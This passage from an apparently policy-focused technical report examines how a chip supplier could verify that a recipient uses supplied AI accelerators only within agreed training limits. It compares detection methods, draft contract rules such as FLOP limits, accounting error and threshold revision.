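Limits in FLOP require the supplier to know how much computation took place as well as what kind. Electricity use is a poor measure of the amount, because the energy per operation depends on the length of the numbers, their values and the chip's settings. Kimpson and colleagues used measurements on A100s to calculate how much hidden work a power record could fail to rule out. In the worst case, it was 1.16 times the most work the machine could do in the declared number format. The figure can exceed one because hidden work might use a faster format.

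With the tightest extra conditions considered, including rerunning the declared work, the share of capacity a recipient could hide fell to 5.9 per cent. For the recipient's 1,000 H100s, that would be about 5 × 10^21 operations a day, enough to pass the draft treaty's lowest limit in two days and the post-training cap in 20. The figures are upper bounds, and H100s might behave somewhat differently from A100s. Even so, a supplier can't tell from a power meter alone whether a recipient has stayed below 10^22 FLOP.

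### Recomputing a sample of answers

Rerunning a sample of the recipient's prompts on an approved copy of the model is difficult because the answers may not match even when the recipient is honest. Small rounding differences, which depend on the chip, the software and how many requests the machine handles at once, can change the output. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 identical requests to a Qwen model produced 80 different answers, even though the model was set to pick the most likely token every time.

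Their method allows for these differences. Language models usually choose each token partly at random, using numbers that the software generates from a starting value called a seed. If the inspector uses the same seed, more than 98 per cent of the tokens match. Where they differ, the method measures how much higher the inspector's copy of the model scored another token, then combines the results over many tokens. The check takes less computation than generating the answer, because the model can process a whole finished answer at once.

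Karvonen and colleagues tested this on several models, including a Llama model with eight billion weights and a Qwen mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion. The method could detect when a provider had secretly rounded the weights to 4 bits. With 300 tokens of output, the AUC was above 0.999, meaning a rounded model almost always looked more suspicious than an honest one. A version that also compares compressed records of the model's internal calculations needed only two tokens. Small changes were harder to detect when the provider and the inspector used different kinds of chip. On the Qwen model, for instance, the method had difficulty detecting a slight increase in the randomness setting.

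This gives a supplier good evidence of which model produced an answer. It should also help detect an unapproved adapter, at least one that noticeably changes the model's output. But the published tests cover rounding, wrong settings and simulated software faults, so it is unclear how small an adapter the method could detect.

Recomputation has two larger gaps. It doesn't show what the chips do when they aren't producing the sampled answers, or what happens to the answers afterwards. If a recipient used a permitted model to generate rollouts for training elsewhere, every rollout would pass the check.

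Several designs would narrow the first gap by accounting for all the data that leaves the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a device on the data centre's internet connection that records a short fingerprint and timestamp for all traffic. The operator would later have to show that its declared work accounted for the traffic. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* adds a way to measure what remains unexplained. The better a permitted computation predicts the outputs, the less room there is in them for the results of undeclared work.

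MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a way to protect confidentiality. The operator would keep the full records, give inspectors only the fingerprints, and then open a random sample inside a secure testing environment. A hospital might accept that more readily than handing over its patients' conversations. There are no results yet for these designs against an operator that is trying to cheat.

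### Amodo Design's prototypes

Some of the equipment already exists. Amodo Design, a hardware engineering firm, hosts the H200 and current probe that both Kimpson and Gargiulo and Kulp used. According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, Amodo also built a prototype in 2026 that uses programmable network cards to limit the traffic of each tray of chips in a rack. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's own version was so easy to cheat because it set the limit in ordinary server software, which the prototype avoids. Amodo has also built physical network taps, which copy the data passing through a cable so that inspectors can examine it.

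Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes how the firm is combining such parts into a pilot system for recomputing outputs. The firm has also tried erasing a rack's memory and checking that nothing remained, which could stop a recipient from building up new weights over a long period. An early test reportedly took about a day and seems to have left more than 100 terabytes of storage unerased. At that speed, regular erasure would take up much of the recipient's time for inference.

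The prototypes show that engineers can build limiters and taps for real machines, but not yet how well the equipment would withstand a recipient determined to defeat it. According to Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, Amodo's own review ranks testing against adversaries among the least developed parts of the field. Lucid plans to spend 18 months on a testbed in which one group builds a monitoring system and another tries to break it.

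### What researchers have tested for each activity

| Activity | Closest published tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier pretraining | Full-weight training on up to eight chips, and simulated data centres | At least 99.6% of disguised multi-chip training caught; at least 96% of undisguised simulated runs caught |
| Full fine-tuning | Network traffic, chip readings and external current | Reliably detected, though network traffic shows it only across machines |
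| Low-rank adapters | Chip readings and external current | Usually detected when undisguised; 43 to 88% when disguised in an unfamiliar way, and at least 98% with an added rule for external current |
| Reinforcement learning | None | Unknown |
| Continual learning | One online-learning workload and 188 short training episodes | All caught on single chips; trained caches and built-in memories untested |

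Nobody has published a test on a frontier pretraining run. The evidence from smaller runs is still encouraging, because using more chips adds communication between them and synchronized activity, which a recipient has to hide. A run on thousands of chips should be easier to detect than the runs in these experiments.

Full fine-tuning has the strongest direct evidence that it can be detected, since three of the methods have detected it on real hardware. Adapter training is also easy to detect in ordinary conditions. When it is disguised, detection depends heavily on whether the inspectors anticipated the type of disguise, and two independent studies found adapters the hardest case.

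There is little evidence on how well reinforcement learning can be told apart from inference. In the runs by Khatri and colleagues, even a perfect classifier for single chips would label 64 of the 80 chips as running inference. If the updates took place on unmonitored machines, it would detect no training. The final weight updates are ordinary training, so the existing methods might well detect them on monitored chips, but this needs to be tested.

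The results for continual learning are better than one might expect. The online-learning workload in Rahman and Tajdari's study updated a model while appearing to run inference. A classifier trained without examples of disguised training detected only 57 per cent of it, while one trained on other disguises detected all of it. Kimpson's short episodes also resemble small, frequent updates. But the experiments don't include trained caches or models with Titans-style memories, where the updates involve far fewer numbers. Saving notes to a text file is inference, so all of these methods should classify it that way.

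Detection therefore works best for large full-weight training, which almost every version of the contract would forbid. There is less evidence on adapters, small RL runs and nightly updates, where suppliers and recipients are most likely to disagree, and almost none on telling permitted training from forbidden training. The Welsh adapter was trained mostly on records of computer use, and a power probe would probably have given similar readings if the adapter had been trained only on Welsh.

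## Four candidate rules and what each asks of inspectors

Monitors can detect training more easily than they can tell one kind of training from another, so the wording of the condition determines how much inspectors have to find out. A supplier could write the condition in at least four ways. The numbers in these draft clauses are only examples.

- The ban: "The recipient may not use the supplied chips to optimise the weights of any AI model, including adapters, trained caches and memories."
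- The list: "The recipient may train only adapters, only on the unmodified models named in the annex, and only with the methods and kinds of data that the annex describes."
- The fixed limit: "The recipient may not use more than 10^22 FLOP to train any one model, counting all training since the chips arrived."
- The relative limit: "The recipient may not train any published model with more than 1 per cent of the FLOP that its developer used to pretrain it, counting all training since the chips arrived."

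The table applies them to the eight-billion-weight model from the earlier calculations.

| Activity | Ban | List | Fixed limit | Relative limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on 15 trillion tokens | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Full fine-tuning on 1 billion tokens | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Adapter trained on 1 billion tokens | Forbidden | Allowed on named models | Allowed | Allowed |
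| RL for 1,000 steps | Updates forbidden, rollouts for use elsewhere allowed | Only if the annex includes it | Allowed | Allowed |
| Nightly updates on 1 billion tokens | Forbidden, except for text memories | Only to an adapter, and if the annex includes it | Allowed for 208 days | Allowed for 150 days |

Only the fixed limit permits any pretraining. With 10^22 FLOP, a recipient could train a new one-billion-weight model on about 1.7 trillion tokens. The relative limit rules this out because it allows only 1 per cent of a model's earlier pretraining, and a new model has had none.

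For full fine-tuning of a dense model, the relative limit also has simple arithmetic. The number of weights cancels:

6P × new tokens ÷ (6P × original tokens) = new tokens ÷ original tokens.

One per cent of 15 trillion tokens is 150 billion, and the ministry has one billion. The ban would stop its project and most of the other language projects described earlier.

### What inspectors have to find out

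Under the ban, inspectors only have to establish whether any training took place. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that inspectors enforcing a rule about AI development need to know how much computing went into development, but not what the rest was for. Under the ban, that amount must be zero. But the ban also covers an hour of adapter training on a single chip, which monitors are likely to miss if the recipient disguises it. The ban would therefore make an honest ministry give up its adapter but might well not stop a dishonest one from training it.

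The list requires inspectors to identify the starting model, the method and the data. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to do this for large runs. Each chip would store a short fingerprint of the weights in its memory at random moments. The recipient would keep a record of the training, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would rerun parts of that record to check that the resulting weights match the stored fingerprints. A false record would be hard to construct because particular data and settings lead almost exactly to particular weights.

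Inspectors could use a genuine record to work out what share of the steps used reinforcement learning, or whether the data included code for attacking computers. Such a record might have shown that the Welsh adapter was trained mostly on records of computer use. But Shavit's proposal is a high-level design with unsolved technical problems, and it doesn't cover small-scale training. For adapters, the chip would also have to save the small added matrices, since the main weights never change.

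To enforce the fixed limit, inspectors need to know how much computation each model used. H100s already have counters that track FLOP, according to Ansari, but Nvidia designed them for debugging and they are a weak defence against a recipient that wants to cheat. Ansari cites an estimate that tamper-resistant meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become common. Until then, inspectors would have to add up the computation in the jobs that the recipient declares and compare the total with what the chips could have done.

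For the relative limit, inspectors also need a reliable figure for the compute used in the original pretraining, which many developers don't publish. The supplier could avoid later arguments by writing a FLOP limit for each model into the annex. The relative limit would then become a set of fixed limits, and inspectors would no longer need to know the percentage.

### Small runs, merged weights and successive adapters

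The ban needs no rule for adding up small training runs, because every run is already a breach. The list, by contrast, doesn't limit the amount of training, so a recipient could train a thousand approved adapters without breaking the rule.

Under either limit, inspectors need something like a family tree for each model. Suppose the ministry fine-tunes a model with 4 × 10^21 FLOP, then trains an adapter on the result with another 4 × 10^21. It then merges in a hospital's adapter that took 3 × 10^21 FLOP to train. The final model has received 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP, which is over the fixed limit, although no single run used half that limit. A recipient could hide one branch of the tree by training a model, having it write answers, and training a fresh copy of the published model on those answers. The count should therefore include the compute used to generate rollouts and other training data, as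 well as the compute the recipient used to train the model that generated them.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) calls a similar trick FLOP "laundering". A recipient could bring the results of an earlier job into a new one as ordinary outside data, and the count would start again from zero. The paper proposes a log that records the FLOP, along with a fingerprint and the size of every input. With a million separate sources, the log would take up only about 30 megabytes. Inspectors can use a fingerprint to match a file to an earlier job or ask where it came from, although it doesn't show how much computation produced the file.

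The ban doesn't cover merging, because averaging or adding weights doesn't optimise anything. A recipient could train adapters on other machines and merge a new one into the model on the supplied chips every week. The ban controls only where training happens, so the supplier would need a separate list of permitted models to control what the chips run.

With the list, the danger is that many small adapters add up to full fine-tuning. An adapter of width 8 can change a matrix in only eight independent directions, which mathematicians call a change of rank 8. If the recipient merges it into the model and trains another, the combined change can have rank 16. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns,

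512 adapters × 8 = 4,096,

so 512 successive adapters could together represent any change that full fine-tuning can make. The word "unmodified" in the draft clause prevents this, because every adapter has to start from the published model. The ministry could still update one adapter every night, since further training doesn't increase its width.

If the relative limit is a percentage of the computation used to train the latest version of a model, the allowance grows with each round of training. Under a limit of one third, like the European criterion, a recipient could multiply the total computation by 4/3 each round. After three rounds, the total would be (4/3)^3 ≈ 2.4 times the original training computation. At 1 per cent a round, doubling the total would take 70 rounds. The draft clause avoids this compounding by measuring the percentage against the original pretraining, but the supplier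 should add that the recipient can't publish its own adapted model and then count that as a new starting point.

Merging can also make it unclear which original model the percentage refers to. Averaging usually works only for models that share an ancestor, so the clause can use that ancestor's pretraining total. If the recipient stitches together parts of unrelated models, the clause could use the smallest pretraining total among them. Otherwise, adding a few layers from a very large model would greatly increase the allowance.

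### How a limit disappears in a large allocation

A limit on each model may be much smaller than the amount of computing that inspectors have to account for. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 1,000 H100s perform

1,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 2,592,000 × 0.4 ≈ 10^24 FLOP

in 30 days. With 100,000 chips, the total is 10^26.

| Training run | Share of 30 days on 1,000 chips | Share of 30 days on 100,000 chips |
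|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10^23 FLOP | 10% | 0.1% |
| 10^24 FLOP | 100% | 1% |

Scher and Thiergart describe how an operator could use compute accounting to show that no large training run took place. The operator declares what its chips did, inspectors verify the declarations by rerunning a sample, and everyone compares the verified total with what the chips could have done in that time. Any forbidden run has to fit into the difference. If inspectors know that difference only to within 5 per cent of the total, a run of 5 × 10^22 FLOP could go unnoticed on 1,000 chips, and one of 5 × 10^24 FLOP on 100,000 chips. The larger run would use more compute than the training of DeepSeek-V3 did.

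Errors of that size are easy to make. When Meta trained Llama 3, its training speed varied by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day, according to Baker and colleagues. Over a month on the recipient's 1,000 chips, that variation is as large as the whole 10^22 limit. Scher and Thiergart give the example of an operator that declares a run of 10^25 FLOP when its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25, because they repeated some operations to save memory. A cheater could give the same explanation for hidden work.

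Inference normally involves no such repetition, so the accounts are somewhat easier for a fleet that does little training. But the share of peak speed that chips achieve varies widely between jobs. Inspectors could assume that the recipient ran every declared job as efficiently as possible, and ask it to explain any leftover chip-hours. A ministry that ran its chatbot at half that efficiency would have half its chip-hours unexplained without having done anything wrong. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could help such a ministry run the software more efficiently.

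Closing the accounts every day would help detect short training runs. The 1,000 chips perform about 3.4 × 10^22 FLOP a day, so a run of 10^22 FLOP in one day would take up 29 per cent of their work. A patient recipient would spread the run over a year, reducing its share to 0.08 per cent. Random errors tend to cancel out over that time, but a constant error, such as a wrong estimate of the chips' efficiency, does not.

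Physical inspection also gets harder as the fleet grows. For a training run the size of GPT-3's (3.14 × 10^23 FLOP), Shavit calculates that inspectors would have to examine 243 chips a year in a fleet of 1,000 and 24,300 in a fleet of 100,000. This would give them a 90 per cent chance of finding a chip with saved weights from the run within a month of its end, provided the run went on to at least twice that size. By the same formula, a limit of 10^22 FLOP would require about 7,600 inspections a year for 1,000 chips and 760,000 for 100,000. Shavit thinks one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year. At that rate, the lower limit would require about eight inspectors for the smaller fleet and 760 for the larger one, compared with about 280 at the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2021.

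The supplier could set the limit as a share of the allocation, such as 10 per cent of a month's work. Inspectors might be able to measure that on a fleet of any size, but with 100,000 chips it would permit a run of 10^25 FLOP, ten times the threshold for the draft treaty's ban. Or the supplier could keep the limit fixed and restrict the allocation. If inspectors can account for computing to within 5 per cent a month, they can measure a limit of 10^23 FLOP only on fleets of up to about 2,000 chips, and a limit of 10^22 FLOP only on fleets of up to 200.

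A third possible rule would limit the recipient's total training rather than the training of each model. No model can have received more than the total, so inspectors would not need to trace which models were built from which. The recipient would also gain nothing by splitting runs, merging their results, or training fifty separate models to just below the limit and keeping the best. But the ministry, the hospitals and the universities would have to share one allowance. Measurement error would also remain a problem, because an annual total of 10^23 FLOP is only 0.8 per cent of what 1,000 chips do in a year.

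Inspectors could reduce that error by counting chips instead of operations. If the recipient did all its permitted training on one marked server with eight H100s, that server could perform only about 10^23 FLOP in a year at 40 per cent of peak speed. Any sign of training on the other 992 chips would be a breach. Baker and colleagues mention locking chips into fixed sets that are impractical for large training runs, which could help keep the marked server separate from the other chips.

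A limit on one recipient's total also has to cover chips from other suppliers. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, compare splitting a training run across cloud companies to structuring in finance, where criminals divide a payment into small amounts to avoid reports. They argue that even finding more than ten providers with enough capacity would be very difficult. This is reassuring for frontier training, but two ordinary providers would have more than enough capacity for 10^22 FLOP. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that the training run INTELLECT-1 synchronised its machines over the internet only once every 38 minutes, and that such splitting would be hard to detect unless providers shared information. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, are more optimistic, but their method relies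 on what cloud companies can observe, and a supplier of raw chips may observe much less.

Even good accounts will sometimes leave a few per cent unexplained. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for clarification, then investigate the site more intensively, and only later demand more intrusive access. In an extreme case, inspectors could require the operator to turn off the chips while they investigate. Partial penalties might discourage a recipient from committing many small, ambiguous violations that add up to a large one.

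### Whether FLOP are a good measure of danger

Both limits are based on the assumption that more training computation makes a model more dangerous. Researchers disagree about how far this is true. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) describes a clear lack of consensus, with some researchers favouring well-designed compute thresholds, some opposing them, and others willing to use them only together with measures closer to the risk.

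Hooker made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). According to the summary in *Beyond Training*, Hooker calls them shortsighted because the relationship between training computation and risk is unstable, and more computation doesn't always mean more risk. Thresholds also don't account for improvements that a developer makes after training, when the model is in use.

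*Beyond Training* also reports four techniques that Pistillo and Villalobos identified for building a model with frontier abilities while staying under a threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller pretrained model, reuse components of existing models, enlarge an existing model, or use unusually large amounts of computation for inference. In the paper's example of the last technique, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training when the model answers in one pass might take only 10^24 if the model makes many attempts or reasons for longer.

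The first three techniques change a model, so the ban covers them on the supplied chips, at least when the recipient trains the modified model. The fixed limit covers them only if they use enough new computation to exceed it. No rule about training can stop extra inference, so before permitting a model, the supplier has to consider what the model could do with a thousand attempts at a problem.

Heim and Koessler defend thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), although they accept that compute can be a poor proxy for risk. They see a threshold as an initial filter that picks out models to examine more closely. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) cites them to support the view that cost and compute thresholds may be the only tenable proxy until governments can evaluate AI risks well themselves.

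Al Ramiah and colleagues, in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), add that the obvious alternative, testing what a model can do, can't address dangers that nobody has thought of. By contrast, regulators can count computation and act on it early.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* adds that a threshold for registering models has little downside, but that the benefits and drawbacks of restricting their use need to be weighed more carefully. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, also call thresholds imperfect but often necessary, and want legislators to decide what a threshold is for before choosing it.

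Given this distinction, an inference-only arrangement could use two compute thresholds. The recipient might have to report any run above 10^21 FLOP, which would take the Thai developers an afternoon of paperwork. The arrangement would prohibit runs above a second, much higher threshold. For runs between the two, the supplier would look at the starting model and the data.

A FLOP limit is a reasonable way to keep a recipient from pretraining, as its defenders argue, because training a model like DeepSeek-V3 from scratch still took more than 10^24 FLOP. But it is a poor way to judge an adapter, as critics argue, because distillation from R1 transferred a great deal of mathematical ability with less than 10^22 FLOP.

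Even supporters of limits disagree widely about where to set them. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists one proposal to reserve training above 10^23 FLOP for a single international laboratory and another that sets the line at 10^24. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), drawing on Heim and Koessler, explains the trade-off. A threshold above the current frontier applies to models whose abilities are hard to predict, and one at the frontier may come too late because the models there may already be dangerous. A threshold below the frontier is the most cautious but may burden harmless projects. The ministry's project is far below the frontier, so this last drawback is the relevant one.

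### Revising the number

A limit that is right when the contract begins will probably become too loose. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, then a supplier that wanted to hold ability constant would have to divide the limit by three every year:

10^22 ÷ 3^5 ≈ 4.1 × 10^19.

After five years, the new limit would be slightly below the 4.8 × 10^19 FLOP that the ministry needs for full fine-tuning. Its project would then be prohibited, even though it began at one two-hundredth of the limit and was still teaching the same case endings to the same model. The estimate is for training language models from scratch, and nobody knows whether fine-tuning improves at the same rate. A supplier that applied the estimate mechanically could prohibit nearly all adaptation within the term of one contract.

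Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, reduced the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2, which equals nearly two years of ordinary progress. They worry most about inventions that make much better use of fine-tuning or inference, because these could come with little warning.

Regulators may want to raise their compute thresholds over time. Ansari reports that the computation used for frontier models has doubled about every six months, and that Erben and colleagues recommend raising the European threshold for systemic risk from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, with periodic reviews. This suits a law meant to cover only the most advanced models, since many more models cross a fixed threshold each year. But a supplier that wants to prevent a particular ability from spreading has to lower its threshold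 as methods improve, so it can't simply copy the revisions of a reporting law.

A rule could avoid constant revision by counting "effective compute", which adjusts for better methods. If a new training method achieved three times as much with each operation, a run of 4 × 10^21 FLOP would count as 1.2 × 10^22. Somebody would have to measure the efficiency of each method, and the result might depend on the task. A list of approved methods would make this manageable, because the supplier could assign each method an efficiency factor before adding it to the list.

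Contracts also need a procedure for changing the limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues want regulators to be able to act quickly, and point to the European Commission's power to update the thresholds in the AI Act without full approval by Parliament. In the draft treaty, the head of the technical body can change a limit immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change expires after 30 days unless the governing council approves it, and each council member has a veto. A two-party contract could copy this by letting the supplier lower the limit for a month, but requiring the recipient's consent or an arbitrator's decision to keep it there. The recipient would also want a guarantee that it could finish any run it had already declared.

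Bommasani and colleagues go further and recommend that policymakers be able to replace the measure as well as its value. This would be sensible for a contract that outlasts the methods it describes.

Lower limits also require inspectors to watch more places. *How to Catch a GPU* argues that chips in a monitored facility remain controllable as the limit falls, because inspectors can watch each chip separately, though this gets more expensive. Enforcement fails first at hidden facilities. Satellites can reliably find sites that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. At a limit of 10^22, a recipient could complete a prohibited run in 18 days on 16 chips in an office building, and nothing the supplier installed in the shared data centre would detect it.

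### Approving each workload in advance

Some researchers think any rule based on totals is too coarse if the recipient may be a determined adversary. The working draft *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* takes this view of rules based on a model's total training FLOP or on the split between training and inference. Two fleets could report the same totals even if one served schools and the other ran a banned model. The draft proposes capturing enough evidence to identify every forward pass and the hardware that performed it, then checking a random sample. One of its example rules would require an AI system to be approved before anyone used it, even inside the organisation that built it.

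Baker and colleagues share part of this concern. They consider the distinction between training and inference too coarse for verifying most of the rules they study, especially as developers use more inference to generate training data.

According to the working draft, the system it proposes would screen millions of workloads a day even with sparse sampling, and would probably have to cost less than 10 per cent as much as the monitored hardware, ideally less than 1 per cent. Inspectors also couldn't tell from a mismatch alone whether it came from cheating, a hardware error or a fault in the checking software. The agreement will soon collapse if they treat every mismatch as a violation, but excusing them all would let a cheater hide among the errors.

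For a small recipient, approval in advance could be simpler than this suggests. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals, four of which require an authority to approve training before it starts. In the draft treaty, the technical body also approves some small changes in advance, so that engineers don't have to stop a run to ask about each one. The ministry could submit a single application for a year of nightly updates, naming the model, the program, the source of the text and a daily maximum in FLOP. Anything not approved would be forbidden, so the parties would no longer need to agree on exactly where inference ends and training begins. The ban, the list and the two limits would become standards for deciding applications.

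Inspectors would still have to make sure the chips ran the approved program. Shavit mentions a technical option in which a trusted server checks and signs a program before the chip will run it, much as Apple's devices run only signed apps. This could delay urgent repairs, and it would give the supplier a veto over ordinary work unless the contract set deadlines and allowed appeals. A signature also would not control the data. An approved training program works just as well on hacking manuals as on schoolbooks, so inspectors would also need to sample the text the ministry used.
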